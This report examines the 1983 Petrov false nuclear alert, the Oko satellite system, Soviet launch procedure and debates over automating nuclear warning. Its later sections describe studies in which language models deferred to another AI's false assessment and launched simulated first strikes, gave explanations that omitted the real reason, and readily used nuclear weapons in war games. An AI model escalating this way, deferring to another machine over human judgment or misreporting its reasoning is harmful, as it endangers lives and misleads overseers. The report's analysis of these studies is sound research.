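# The Petrov Episode in Arguments Against Automating Nuclear Warning and Launch Decisions

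## The 1983 false alert and the Soviet warning system

Shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983, the Soviet satellite warning system falsely indicated that the United States had launched a nuclear missile at the Soviet Union, and within minutes it indicated four more. Stanislav Petrov, the lieutenant colonel on duty at the satellite command center south of Moscow, judged the alert false and telephoned the next command post to say so. The Soviet Union did not retaliate, and the public did not learn of the incident until the 1990s.

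The episode has become a standard case in the debate over how far states should automate nuclear decisions. Opponents of automation argue that a machine in Petrov's place would have escalated the alarm, whereas Petrov did not. Some critics answer that Soviet procedure would have stopped the alarm anyway, others that better software could have caught the error, and still others that a human check is a weak safeguard. These positions depend on fairly technical details, including what the satellites measured, what the computer did with the measurements and what Petrov's job allowed him to do.

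In this report, a false alert is a warning of an attack that is not taking place. An early-warning system consists of the satellites, radars, computers and command posts that detect missile launches and report them to a country's leaders.

### The four steps of a nuclear response

A nuclear response to a missile attack takes four steps: sensors detect a signal, a person or program assesses whether it is an attack, leaders decide to respond, and crews and equipment carry out the launch. A state can automate any of these steps and leave the rest to people. By 1983 the Soviet Union had automated detection and much of the assessment, at least for its satellites. A computer classified the signals and raised the alarm by itself, and the officers on duty checked the result. Petrov worked on assessment and could not launch anything. Several command posts stood between the satellite center and the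 leaders who could order a launch.

The best protection against a false alert at the assessment step is corroboration by a second sensor that works on a different physical principle. Podvig (1994), an early study by the arms-control researcher Pavel Podvig, treats the Soviet satellites and radars as two such layers. The satellites detect the heat of a missile's engine soon after launch, and the radars detect the missile or its warheads later, once they rise above the horizon. Sunlight can trigger an infrared detector but produces no radar echo, so an accident is unlikely to set off both layers at once. But the Soviet Union never completed its radar network, so it could not strictly require confirmation from both layers, which made the satellites more important.

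An American false alarm four years earlier shows the value of a second source. *False alarm, nuclear danger* (Forden, Podvig and Postol, 2000) describes how a training tape simulating a massive Soviet strike ended up in a live computer at the Cheyenne Mountain command center in Colorado in November 1979. Missile crews received warning of an attack. Officials discovered the mistake when they checked the raw data from American early-warning satellites, which showed no launches.

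The harm an uncorrected false alert could do depends on when a country plans to fire. Under launch on warning, it fires its missiles when sensors report an attack, before any warhead lands. Under launch under attack, in the sense used here for Soviet plans, it fires its surviving missiles after the first warheads explode but before the attack ends. Under retaliation after impact, which Soviet planners called the retaliatory strike, it absorbs the attack and then fires back with what survives. A false alert is most dangerous under launch on warning, because under the other two postures a country fires only after real explosions.

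Specialists disagree about the Soviet Union's launch posture. The command-and-control scholar Bruce Blair (2014) holds that the Soviets followed the United States into an accident-prone policy of launch on warning. Podvig (2025), in *Soviet and Russian false alarms and nuclear weapons incidents*, holds that Soviet planners considered launch on warning in the late 1960s and rejected it, relied on retaliation after impact through the 1970s, and began moving toward launch under attack in the early 1980s. Much of the argument about what Petrov prevented depends on this question.

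### How Oko worked

*History and the Current Status of the Russian Early-Warning System* (Podvig, 2002) describes a system with two main components, a network of radars and a set of satellites. The first-generation satellite system, called Oko (Russian for "eye"), was meant to give more warning time. Radar beams do not bend around the curve of the Earth, so Soviet radars might detect American missiles only in the last seven to ten minutes of a flight of about 35 minutes, according to *The Dead Hand* (Hoffman, 2010), a journalist's history of the late arms race. Satellites that detected the launch itself would add ten or perhaps twelve minutes. Forden and colleagues give somewhat larger figures, about 15 minutes of warning from radar alone and perhaps 30 with satellites.

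Each Oko satellite flew in a Molniya orbit, a long ellipse that took about 12 hours to complete and ranged from about 1,200 km above the Earth to about 32,000 km. A satellite in such an orbit moves slowest near its high point, so it spends hours there. Once a day, each Oko satellite reached its high point over northern Europe, where it viewed the American missile fields close to the visible edge of the Earth. The satellites took turns watching, usually for about six hours each.

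Soviet designers aimed their satellites at the edge of the Earth to reduce the chance that a natural phenomenon would look like a missile, according to PBS's *False Alarms in the Nuclear Age*. Once a missile climbs above the edge, it has black space behind it, and its hot exhaust stands out. American satellites of the period looked down on the whole face of the planet, where a missile would appear against sunlit clouds, snow and sea.

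The choice of wavelength gave further protection. Forden and colleagues infer that the Soviet detectors worked in narrow infrared bands around 2.7 or 4.3 micrometers. Rocket exhaust consists largely of hot water vapor and carbon dioxide, which radiate strongly in those bands. The cold water vapor and carbon dioxide in the atmosphere absorb the same wavelengths, so sunlight reflected from low clouds or the ground loses most of its strength in these bands before it reaches the satellite. It loses more when the line of sight grazes the Earth and passes through more air.

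Using these wavelengths delayed detection, because the lower atmosphere hides the missile too. At 2.7 micrometers, a satellite would detect a missile only once it had climbed to 10 to 15 km, and at 4.3 micrometers, only at 30 to 40 km. The designers accepted missing roughly the first minute of a missile's flight to reduce false alerts.

Oko satellites did little or no analysis on board and sent their raw data down for a computer on the ground to analyze. The American satellites filtered out most of the background on board. According to Forden and colleagues, the American sensor swept the Earth every ten seconds, and one filter compared the light from each patch of ground, about a kilometer square, with the light from the sweeps before and after. Between sweeps, a missile would usually have moved into another square, while most natural glints would hardly have moved. Forden and colleagues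 thought a similar filter was possible in principle with the Soviet data. They also saw an advantage in the Soviet method, which left a detailed record of natural backgrounds that engineers could later use to improve the system.

Serpukhov-15, the command center where Petrov worked, used an M-10 computer, which Hoffman calls the best supercomputer in the Soviet Union. A satellite would normally pick up 15 or 20 objects of interest. The M-10 compared each with the known characteristics of a rocket flare, discarded those that did not match and took up new ones. The satellites also carried an optical telescope, and operators watched its picture for the flare of a launch. The images were so dim that these operators had to sit in a darkened room for two hours before they could make anything out.

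The system was new and unreliable. The Soviet Union launched 13 satellites in a test phase between 1972 and 1979, and only seven worked for more than 100 days. The military accepted Oko for service in December 1982, nine months before the false alert. By Hoffman's account it was still not ready, and superiors told Petrov's team that the shortcomings would be fixed later and that the team should compensate for them in the meantime.

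### How sunlight could pass for a launch

The usual explanation of the error is that the system misidentified sunlight reflected from high clouds over an American missile base as burning rocket engines. This explanation comes from a reconstruction of that night's geometry by Forden and colleagues. The satellite on watch, Cosmos 1382, was just reaching the highest point of its orbit. When the alarm sounded, a straight line from the satellite through Malmstrom Air Force Base in Montana, the main field of American land-based missiles, would have pointed at the sun.

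Two further conditions would then have made reflected sunlight look like a missile launch. First, high-altitude clouds lie above most of the air that normally absorbs sunlight in the detectors' bands, so light from them arrives much less weakened. Second, close to the autumnal equinox, the sun, the missile fields and the satellite could line up so that clouds acted as mirrors, sending far more light toward the detectors than they do when they scatter it in every direction. The designers had chosen the grazing view to suppress reflected sunlight, but in this alignment it greatly increased the reflection. As successive clouds caught the light, the system would have reported a series of launches.

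The three authors present this as a guess, because they calculated the alignment but did not establish that there were high clouds over Montana that day. Their supporting evidence is circumstantial. The following year, the Soviet Union apparently began to dedicate a satellite in geostationary orbit over the eastern Atlantic to backing up the others. This guaranteed a second view of the American missile fields, from an angle so different that a reflection dazzling one satellite would miss the other.

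Later retellings tend to present the cloud explanation as a finding rather than a guess. Washington Monthly's *Russia's Antiquated Nuclear Warning System Jeopardizes Us All* (2022), for instance, attributes it to an investigation. According to Podvig, the Soviet commission of inquiry reportedly reached the more general conclusion that the software had processed the signal incorrectly in difficult lighting conditions. The two explanations are compatible, since clouds would account for the bright signal and the software for the computer's failure to reject it.

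Hoffman reports that the missile fields were passing from daylight into twilight during Petrov's shift, and that the operators knew twilight often confused the satellites and computers, so they watched closely. But they had not seen it produce a launch warning before.

### The night of 26 September

Relations between the superpowers were very bad that autumn. President Reagan had called the Soviet Union an "evil empire" in March. A few weeks before the false alert, Soviet air defense forces had shot down a Korean airliner, killing 269 people. The United States was about to deploy new missiles in Europe, and NATO was preparing a nuclear exercise, Able Archer 83. Documents in the National Security Archive's *The Soviet Side of the 1983 War Scare* (2018) confirm that senior figures in Soviet intelligence, the military and the Politburo feared, to varying degrees, a Western first strike under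 cover of an exercise. Detecting preparations for such an attack had been a main objective of the KGB since 1981.

Petrov was 44 and more of an engineer than a soldier. As deputy chief of the department for combat algorithms, he spent most days at a desk, dealing with faults and adjusting the software. Twice a month he took a shift as commander to stay familiar with the system in operation. About a dozen specialists worked under him that night. The satellite on watch, which the crew called No. 5, was the most sensitive in the fleet, and it was sending the computer more than 30 objects instead of the usual 15 to 20. Petrov attributed the higher number to its sensitivity.

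This account follows Hoffman's sequence and adds details from Petrov's later interviews. At 12:15 a.m. a normally dark panel lit up with the word "launch" in red letters. A siren sounded, and a light marked one of the American missile bases on the wall map. The computer rated the warning's reliability as high; Petrov recalled the rating as "highest" in the BBC's *Stanislav Petrov* (2013). The operators jumped up from their consoles and looked to Petrov, who ordered them to sit down and check the system.

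A full check took ten minutes, and Petrov did not think he could wait that long. He found no sign of a missile in the data from the optical telescope, and the observers in the darkened room had seen nothing either. Before the check was complete, he telephoned the duty officer at the higher command post and reported a false alarm. The officer accepted this without asking for a reason.

Petrov was still holding the telephone when, about two minutes after the first warning, the panel reported a second launch. Three more followed. Because the computer had registered several launches, it changed its message from "launch" to "missile attack", and a signal went automatically to higher levels of the military. The crew checked the equipment and software and found no malfunction. The telescope still showed nothing, and neither did the radars, although it was probably too early for radar to detect anything.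 Petrov told the duty officer a second time that the alarm was false.

Petrov then had to wait. He told the BBC that he knew after 23 minutes that he had been right, because the effects of a real strike would have been noticeable by then.

### Petrov's reasons

The reason Petrov gave most often was the small number of missiles. "When people start a war, they don't start it with only five missiles," he told Hoffman, whose 1999 report for the Washington Post brought the story to many English-speaking readers. His training had taught him to expect a massive American attack, and an attack with five missiles would have left the Soviet arsenal largely intact and invited full retaliation. This reasoning already applied when Petrov made his first call, because the computer had then reported only one missile. By that point he had also considered an accidental or unauthorized launch and thought it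 unlikely, because he knew of the locks and precautions around the weapons.

Petrov also doubted the warning system. Oko had entered service less than a year before, and he knew that it had malfunctioned. Podvig, relying on Petrov's account, adds that a surprise American attack seemed improbable despite the tension. Hoffman likewise writes that Petrov heard the rhetoric of both governments but did not believe they would go to war.

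The alert also lacked confirmation. The telescope showed no flare, and Petrov later mentioned that the radars had detected nothing either. The missing flare was evidence against a launch, because the optical channel should have shown burning missiles, but it was weak evidence because the pictures were so faint. The lack of radar detections was even weaker evidence, since the radars could hardly have detected a missile so soon, even in a real attack.

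In the BBC interview Petrov also gave an odder reason for doubting the alert, which was that it looked too good. A suspected launch had to pass 28 or 29 "security levels" before the system would confirm it, and he was not sure that a real target could pass all of them under those circumstances. The computer's high rating was meant to reassure the operator, but it made him more suspicious. He worked on the software and had a sense of how its output normally looked.

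Petrov was not certain that the alert was false. Washington Monthly repeats his remark about "a funny feeling in my gut" and, like the BBC, reports that he put the odds at 50-50. The BBC also reports his admission that he was never absolutely sure. Yet he told the duty officer without qualification that it was a false alarm. If his later estimate is accurate, he believed at the time that there was about a one in two chance that an attack was under way. Arguments that present Petrov as a man who knew the machine was wrong should take account of that estimate, because it suggests that he made a correct judgment under deep uncertainty.

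Petrov gave the estimate and the reasons years after the event, when he knew how it had ended. People who explain an old decision often make it sound more orderly than it was. Petrov's own descriptions of the moment include a good deal of fear. In Hoffman's account his legs felt paralyzed, and in the BBC's he froze for a few seconds, staring at the screen.

### Inquiry and reprimand

The Soviet military took the incident seriously. According to Podvig, alarms from the early-warning system reached the General Staff fairly regularly, but this one led to a high-level commission that reported to the minister of defense. The commission reportedly blamed the software.

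Petrov remembered the inquiry as hostile. Forden and colleagues relay his belief that the investigators wanted a scapegoat because they would otherwise have had to admit that the military had rushed flawed equipment into service. A few days after the incident, he received an official reprimand. He told the BBC that it was for mistakes in the logbook, not for his decision about the alarm. Petrov's own account does not support the popular versions in which the army punished him for disobedience.

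Engineers later modified Oko's hardware and software to filter out such reflections, in addition to the geostationary backup.

### Where the story comes from and where accounts conflict

Podvig describes the documentary evidence on Soviet nuclear accidents as virtually nonexistent. Historians rely on memoirs, semi-official histories and interviews, and for September 1983 they depend mainly on two men. General Yuri Votintsev, who had commanded the Soviet missile-defense and early-warning forces, published recollections in a Russian military history journal in 1993, and these are Podvig's source for the commission and its finding. Petrov supplied nearly everything else. He kept silent for ten years and then gave interviews for more than two decades. Hoffman used his conversations with Petrov in the newspaper report and later in *The Dead Hand*. Petrov also spoke to the BBC in 2013 and to the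 radio program The World in 2016. WGBH's *The Unsung Soviet Officer Who Averted Nuclear War* (2017) draws on the 2016 interview.

The number of publications makes the night seem better attested than it is. Podvig's chronology of events inside the command center cites Hoffman's book and Hoffman's 2006 interview with Petrov, so its agreement with Hoffman's account does not independently confirm those events. Podvig does add his own knowledge of the command system around the center.

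Several of the conflicts are minor. Hoffman has Petrov's shift begin at 7 p.m. on 26 September, which would put the alarm in the first hour of the 27th. Forden and colleagues and the BBC place the alarm early on the 26th, so the shift must have begun the evening before. Hoffman and Podvig count seven working satellites, and Forden and colleagues count nine. The BBC article mentions "satellite radar operators" who told Petrov that they had registered no missiles. These may well be Hoffman's telescope observers, mislabeled, because Hoffman places such observers in the same building and Podvig also mentions a failed visual check. If so, there is less evidence than there seems to be that radar contradicted the satellites, which is one of the best-known details of the story.

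The most important conflict between the accounts is over what Petrov did with the alarm. In one version, he withheld it. The BBC article states that he decided not to report the launches to his superiors, and it calls this a breach of his instructions. Forden and colleagues similarly write that he "took no action", and they describe his center as the place that had to validate a satellite warning before it went on to the main early-warning command center. In this version, the higher command posts would have learned of an attack only through him.

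In the other version, Petrov could not have kept the alarm from his superiors. Podvig reports that it went automatically to the command center of the early-warning army, and that Petrov then told the center that he judged it to be false.

The evidence favors Podvig's version. Hoffman's account, which comes from Petrov, includes both the telephone calls and the automatic signal. Forden and colleagues allowed in 2000 that the warnings might have gone to the General Staff automatically, because Petrov recalled calls from superiors asking for more information, which they would not have made unless the alarm had already reached them. Even the BBC article says Petrov telephoned the duty officer at army headquarters to report a malfunction, which is hard to reconcile with its statement that he reported nothing. The confusion most likely arose because Petrov declined to report an attack and some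 writers took this to mean that he made no report at all.

In Hoffman's account, the computer sent its automatic message only when the warning rose from a single launch to a missile attack, and Petrov had made his first call by then. If that is right, Petrov told the army command post that the first launch was false before the computer's message about several launches arrived. How far that message traveled is less certain. Podvig writes that it appears to have passed through the entire chain to the central command post of the General Staff, along with Petrov's assessment, but nobody has published a record from the receiving end.

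## The argument that a machine would have escalated

In its strongest form, the argument that a machine in Petrov's place would have escalated the alarm has three premises and a conclusion:

1. The computer classified the signal as a missile attack and gave the warning a high reliability rating.
2. Petrov overrode the computer with knowledge that it lacked. He had a view of how an American attack would begin, he knew that Oko was new and unreliable, and he knew what its output normally looked like.
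3. A machine in Petrov's place would have had no such knowledge, and no reluctance to confirm a report that might start a war.
4. Escalation was therefore likely.

The claim that a machine would have escalated can be read narrowly, to mean that it would have reported the attack as real to the next command post, or broadly, to mean that Soviet leaders would have fired their missiles. The narrow claim is easy to accept, because the computer's automatic signal did roughly this that night. Without Petrov, the higher command posts would have received the same signal but no call from the duty officer saying it was false.

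The broad claim also depends on the premise that commanders who received an uncontradicted alarm would have ordered a launch. That premise is about Soviet procedure and launch posture rather than machines, and most writers who use the episode against automation assume it without much argument.

### How far the versions go

*An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside, 2023) makes one of the broadest claims. It says that Soviet protocol required a nuclear counterstrike after such a warning, and that a counterstrike was likely if Petrov had passed the warning on. Its claim about the machine is weaker: with an AI in control, the false alarm "could have triggered a nuclear war." An AI in control would have had much more power than Petrov did, so this version of the argument automates the decision and the launch as well as the assessment.

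In *Nuclear War from a Cosmic Perspective*, the physicist Max Tegmark (2015) argues that Petrov departed from protocol because he was human, and that a computer would have followed it. He expects militaries to find computers almost irresistible once they follow protocol more reliably than people do. On this view, greater reliability could make a machine more dangerous. As for the consequences, Tegmark says only that some analysts speculate that a war might have started.

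Tegmark also makes an argument about inhibition that is separate from the point about Petrov. He imagines a president who can obtain the launch codes only by stabbing a friend who carries them next to her heart. He argues that this president would hesitate more than one who only has to press a button, and that a president who delegates the decision to an AI system in advance would hesitate least, because he never authorizes a particular launch. This gives a reason to expect that automation would weaken leaders' restraint, but it does not show how a machine would have interpreted the signals at Serpukhov-15.

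Fujimoto and Benz (2026), in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, describe Petrov's judgment as an act of disobedience in a system that favors protocol and efficiency. They ask whether military AI systems can permit such disobedience, and suggest that if the systems are too dangerous to allow it, people should question whether to build them at all. They present this as a problem for designers and do not predict what a machine would have done in 1983.

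Describing Petrov as disobeying protocol fits the evidence poorly, because he did make a report, and an officer whose job is to check a computer's result does not disobey by rejecting it. Whether an obedient machine would have confirmed the warning also depends on the rule it was given. A program told to confirm every warning with a high rating would have confirmed this one, but a program told to wait until the optical telescope showed a flare would have held it back.

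Horowitz, Scharre and Velez-Green (2019), in *A Stable Nuclear Future?*, treat the episode as a case of an officer who escaped automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output and overlook evidence against it. The siren, the red screen and the wording of the alert made that bias more likely. The satellites had measured a flash of infrared light, but the panel displayed "launch" and then "missile attack", which are interpretations. Horowitz and colleagues suggest that a system reporting a "flash" would have been more transparent, although the officer would then have had to interpret it himself. They do not claim that a machine in Petrov's place would have caused a war, and they think that well-designed automation could reduce false alarms.

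Chatham House's *What happens if AI goes nuclear?* (2025) is even more tentative. It cites 1983 as an example of the false positives that AI might add to early warning, but acknowledges that AI might also give leaders more time to decide. These modest versions of the argument are the easiest to defend because they rely only on the fact that an automated system raised a convincing false alert and a person doubted it.

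### Context and the fear of being wrong

Part of the argument applies however accurate the sensors are. To interpret an alert, someone has to judge whether the adversary is likely to be attacking at all. Horowitz and colleagues point out that people can draw on many contextual factors to do so, but the experts who write rules for a program may not know what would reliably indicate a coming nuclear attack. A system that learns from examples has no examples of such an attack, so at best it could report that something is out of the ordinary.

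*Man and Machine* (2013) describes an American false alarm on 5 October 1960, when the Ballistic Missile Early Warning System indicated several launches from Siberia. The alarm was at level 5, meaning a 99.9 percent likelihood of an attack. But the Soviet leader was in New York at the time, which made an attack on the United States very unlikely. The radar had no access to this context, and a better radar would not have had it either.

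Context matters so much because the chance that an alert is real depends on how likely an attack was beforehand. To take invented numbers, suppose that a sensor detects every real attack and gives a false alert on one night in 1,000, and that the chance of an attack on any given night is one in 100,000. Over 100,000 nights, the sensor would raise about 100 false alerts and one true one. Any single alert would have about a one percent chance of being real, even though the sensor is right on 99.9 percent of nights. Context changes the estimate of how likely an attack was before the alert, as when a foreign leader's visit lowers it or a crisis raises it.

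Context can also mislead. In September 1983 much of it pointed toward war, and an officer who shared the fears of senior Soviet intelligence officials might have found the alert more believable than Petrov did. Horowitz and colleagues describe a KGB computer program called VRYAN, which was meant to tell Soviet leaders when they would need to strike first. The context that intelligence officers supplied made the program's assessments worse, because they tended to feed it reports that matched what the leaders already believed. The assessments then reinforced the leaders' fears.

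Fear of the consequences is separate from context. Let *p* be the probability that an attack is real, *F* the harm from confirming a false alert and *M* the harm from dismissing a real one. Confirming the alert is better only if *p* is greater than *F*/(*F* + *M*). If a false confirmation would be nine times as harmful as a missed attack, the threshold is 90 percent. Petrov's unqualified report of a false alarm at 50-50 odds makes sense if he feared starting a war much more than missing an attack, although the reasons he usually gave concerned the evidence. A program that chose the likelier explanation would have had no reason to prefer either one at those odds.

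But designers can write a high threshold into a program, so the premise that a machine would have no reluctance, though true of the 1983 computer, may not hold for others. The threshold they choose will depend on what their government fears. According to Horowitz and colleagues, Chinese officials worry more about missing a real attack than about a false alarm, because they doubt that their forces would survive a surprise strike. A state that is confident it could retaliate after an attack loses less by dismissing a true warning, so it can accept a higher threshold.

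### What one error can show

The 1983 error was one classifier's response to one unusual pattern of light, so it does not show what every machine would do. "A machine in Petrov's place" could also mean several arrangements. If the Soviet military had removed the officer and connected the M-10 to the next command post, the false warning would certainly have gone through unopposed. If it had installed a second program to check the first, the result would have depended on that program's data and rules. The 1983 computer's failure also does not show whether newer software could have caught the error.

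A single case cannot give an error rate for machines or people. One correct judgment in one attempt is weak evidence of how often duty officers judge correctly, since by the usual statistical standard it rules out only success rates below five percent. The computer presumably discarded a great many harmless objects in routine operation, but people don't recount those successes, so its known record is incomplete too. To compare officers with machines, a researcher would need the errors of both over many alerts, including the alerts that officers wrongly believed.

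Tao's *AI-nuclear integration*, a summary of an undergraduate thesis, describes an experiment that put machines in a position closer to Petrov's. Tao gave people and two older language models, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, a series of imaginary crises between the United States and North Korea. Each crisis came with 25 early-warning indicators, and some participants also received a risk assessment that they believed came from an AI system. In the last crisis, the indicators did not suggest high risk, but the assessment put the chance of a North Korean launch at 67 percent and recommended striking first.

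Given only the data, without the AI assessment, neither model launched in any of its ten runs. When an AI system whose assessments had been reliable in the earlier crises reported an attack, GPT-3.5 launched in nine of ten runs and GPT-4 in four. The share of human participants who launched rose from about 9 percent to 31 percent. The models' results give some support to the worry that a second machine would have deferred to the first.

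These results give limited support to the argument that a machine would have escalated. The samples were small, the models are several generations old, and the choice was whether to strike first, whereas Petrov had to say whether an alert was real. GPT-3.5's explanations were also unreliable. In five of its nine launches, the explanation did not mention the AI assessment and described the warning data as dangerous, although the same data had never led it to launch before.

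### Language models in crisis games

Newer models have produced more dramatic results. In *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), Kenneth Payne, a professor of strategy at King's College London, had OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of two fictional nuclear powers loosely based on the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. Each pair of models played six games and each model played one against itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns. On every turn, both sides assessed the situation, predicted the opponent's move, announced an intention and chose an action, which did not have to match the announcement. The 30 available actions ranged from complete surrender to nuclear attack on the enemy's capital and cities.

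Payne reports tactical nuclear use in 95 percent of the games and threats of strategic nuclear attack in 76 percent. "The agents are sanguine about crossing the nuclear threshold," he told Axios (*AI really likes using nuclear weapons in simulated war scenarios*, 2026). Full-scale nuclear war occurred three times. Gemini chose it once. In the other two cases, GPT-5.2 chose a lower step, and the game's accident simulation raised it to the maximum. No model chose any of the eight actions that involved a concession, even when it was losing.

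The 95 percent figure describes two different results. King's College London's press release, *King's study finds AI chose nuclear signalling in 95% of simulated crises* (2026), applies it to nuclear threats in the headline and to tactical nuclear use in a quotation from Payne. The paper reports both, with tactical use in 95 percent of games and nuclear signals by both sides in 95 percent. These are shares of games rather than of decisions, and a game counts towards the tactical-use figure if either side crosses that threshold once.

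Some actions above the threshold for tactical nuclear use do not involve firing a weapon. Payne gave each action a number, hidden from the models, and counted those at 450 or above as tactical use. Two of these, at 850 and 950, are threats or preparations for a strategic strike, and in one game Claude described the lower one as "staying below actual nuclear use." If the count includes every action above the line, as its label suggests, some of the games in the 95 percent may have involved a grave threat but no nuclear detonation. Accidents could also have pushed a nuclear threat over the line.

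The scoring rewarded escalation. After each turn, the side that chose the higher action gained territory in proportion to the gap between the two actions, and a large enough lead won the game outright. Threats of strategic attack counted for much less until one side had crossed the tactical threshold, so crossing it brought an advantage. The models received the results of each turn but not the numbers. Nuclear combat destroyed forces on both sides, but a player could still win after using nuclear weapons, and nothing in the score was equivalent to millions of deaths.

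Some of the scenarios also pushed the models toward escalation. In one, the models read that the enemy was preparing a massive first strike and that failure to act preemptively "means certain destruction." Deadlines had a particularly large effect on GPT-5.2, which crossed the tactical threshold in 17 percent of its games without a scenario deadline and in every game with one.

These games test a different task from Petrov's. A player in Payne's simulation chooses how to respond to an opponent whose past moves are known, whereas Petrov had to decide whether there was any attack to respond to. The first-strike scenario stated that intelligence agencies had high confidence in the danger, which is close to the claim that Petrov had to doubt. Even the simulated accidents differ from a false alert, because the opponent sees a real action without knowing that it was unintended. The study therefore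 provides very little evidence about whether a language model would have recognized the satellite warning as false.

Payne's study is more directly relevant to the premise about reluctance. The models mostly discussed tactical nuclear weapons as useful instruments, and Payne suggests that they may lack the fear that has helped restrain human leaders. However, Claude never chose full-scale nuclear war, and GPT-5.2 tried to confine its strikes to military targets.

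*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026), from the Center for Strategic and International Studies and the company Scale AI, shows how much the test format matters. It asked eight models, including GPT-5.2, to recommend one of five actions in each of 76 crisis scenarios. It posed each scenario as a single question, in several versions, and ran every version five times. Every model recommended using nuclear weapons in fewer than 2 percent of its answers, but recommended nuclear threats in 8 to 22 percent, depending on the model.

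Part of the gap between 2 percent and 95 percent arises because each game contains many choices. An average game in Payne's tournament lasted about 16 turns and included about 31 choices. If each choice had an independent 2 percent chance of being nuclear use, a little under half of such games would include at least one. The rest of the gap presumably comes from the scoring, the deadlines, the accidents, the different models and an opponent who also escalates. Jensen and colleagues also found their own results unstable, with all five runs giving the same answer for only 43 percent of the crisis prompts. Neither study tested human players on its scenarios, so neither can show whether the models were more or less willing to use nuclear weapons than people would have been.

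### Whether leaders would hand over the decision

AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* (June 2026), a commentary, rejects the premise of Payne's study. It argues that no government is likely to let a machine decide on a nuclear launch, so how models behave in that role matters little in practice. Political leaders would not surrender the most important decision of their lives, and authoritarian leaders are especially unwilling to give up control. Democratic leaders who proposed it would face a public outcry. The commentary adds that existing laws and agreements already favor keeping the decision with humans, that no data from nuclear wars exist to train a system on, and that an enemy might manipulate the system's inputs.

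The commentary also argues that armed forces have little use for such a system. AI helps them find and strike thousands of moving targets in a conventional war, while nuclear weapons are mostly aimed at large targets chosen in advance. A study of more than 9,000 AI-related requests for proposals from the Chinese military found none that concerned nuclear decisions.

This objection is reasonable against the idea of an AI that fires missiles on its own, and against the version of the Petrov argument that puts an AI "in control." Payne accepts much of it, writing that nobody proposes to let language models make nuclear decisions. But the claim that no government would ever delegate such decisions may be too strong. Horowitz and colleagues expect the temptation to be greatest for states that fear losing their ability to retaliate, and such states may judge the risks differently from the United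 States.

The objection also barely affects the narrower version of the argument, because a government can automate more of Petrov's work while its leaders keep full authority to fire. The commentary says that leaders would not blindly follow a machine's advice against their own judgment. But an early-warning system reports that missiles are on their way rather than giving advice, and leaders would have only minutes to form their own judgment. AI Frontiers itself lists misperception and shrinking decision times among the ways AI could lead people into a nuclear war.

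## The argument that Soviet procedure would have stopped the alarm without Petrov

The claim that a machine in Petrov's place would have caused a war assumes that Soviet leaders would have fired missiles on an alarm that nobody had contradicted. Pavel Podvig rejects that assumption. He made his case in an October 2022 post, *Did Stanislav Petrov Save the World in 1983?*, on the website of his Russian Nuclear Forces Project, and restated it more fully and more cautiously in his 2025 working paper. Podvig thinks Petrov made the right call and deserves praise for it, but he disputes the popular conclusion that the call averted a nuclear war. As far as he knows, Petrov himself never claimed that it did.

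He argues that the Soviet Union had structured its forces to absorb an attack and retaliate afterwards, so an alarm was not a signal to fire. The computer automatically sent the alarm up the chain of command, where at least three command posts above Petrov's would have assessed it. In his view, if all of them had failed to recognize the error, the General Staff and the political leaders would at most have issued a preliminary command, which made a launch possible but did not order one. The missiles would then have stayed in their silos unless sensors detected nuclear explosions on Soviet territory, and there would have been none because no American missiles were in the air.

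The argument depends mostly on the requirement to wait for explosions before launching. If Soviet leaders would have kept to it, the error would have become obvious about half an hour later, even if every officer in the chain had believed the alarm. If they were prepared to fire sooner, the outcome depended on whether someone in the higher command posts caught the mistake in time.

### The command posts above Serpukhov-15

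Petrov's center belonged to the division that operated the satellites. That division and those that operated the radars formed the Third Early-Warning Army, part of the Air Defense Forces. According to Podvig, warnings went from the division to the army's command post, which added its own assessment, then to the main command center of the Air Defense Forces, and finally to the command center of the General Staff. Only the General Staff could begin the procedure for a nuclear response.

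It is less clear that the intermediate command posts could have held an alarm back. Podvig allows that they may have had to confirm some alarms before passing them on, but also that the system may have sent the most serious ones straight to the top, with the assessments following. According to *The Structure and Operations of Strategic Nuclear Forces*, a chapter of the 2001 book *Russian Strategic Nuclear Forces*, edited by Podvig, the signal might go to the highest levels without confirmation once the number of detected launches passed a certain minimum. The 1983 alarm grew to five launches and apparently reached the General Staff automatically. If so, the three command posts could advise the leaders to disregard the alarm but could not hold it back.

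The three command posts were not independent checks either, because for the first part of the night's alarm officers at every level depended on the same satellite. Suppose each post would wrongly accept a convincing false alert one time in five, an invented figure. If their errors were unrelated, all three would accept it in fewer than 1 percent of cases. If they all drew the same conclusion from the same data, the figure would stay at 20 percent. The real situation presumably fell between these two cases, since the officers at least had different experience and superiors.

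In 2022 Podvig called it certain that someone would have recognized the alarm as false at some stage. By 2025 he called it likely, and added that there is no evidence that the higher command posts were preparing to treat the alarm as real. The later wording is easier to defend, because without a record from those command posts, a lack of evidence about what their officers believed is only weakly reassuring.

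### The preliminary command

In peacetime, according to Podvig, Soviet missile forces were physically incapable of carrying out a launch order. The preliminary command removed that obstacle. His 2025 paper describes a sequence with several points at which it could stop:

1. The early-warning system raises an alarm and indicates its scale, such as a single target, a group of targets or a massive launch.
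2. The duty officer at the General Staff validates the alarm and sets up a conference call with the leaders over a secure network called Kavkaz. Podvig believes that the call had to include the general secretary, the minister of defense and the chief of the General Staff, though he has no reliable information about exactly who was required.
3. If the leaders agree, they send the preliminary command. This connects the channels through which a launch order can travel. It also authorizes a reserve command post to order a launch itself, provided that it has lost contact with the leadership and the General Staff and has confirmed nuclear explosions.
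4. The General Staff waits for positive confirmation of the attack, which it expects to come from nuclear explosions on Soviet territory.
5. The leaders decide whether to retaliate. They might choose not to, for example if a single warhead had exploded and they thought its launch was an accident.
6. If they do decide to retaliate, the General Staff sends the launch order and the codes that release the weapons.

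The leaders could take the third step without committing themselves to the fifth, so Podvig thinks the threshold for a preliminary command was not very high. The 1983 alarm might have led to that command if everyone had believed it, but the process would then have stalled at the fourth step.

A mistaken preliminary command would still have carried some risk, because it would have removed a physical barrier to launch and given a reserve command post conditional authority at a time of extreme anxiety. The 2001 chapter also warns that an adversary may interpret a higher state of readiness as preparation to attack, but it reports that the few Soviet nuclear alerts were limited and that American intelligence did not detect them.

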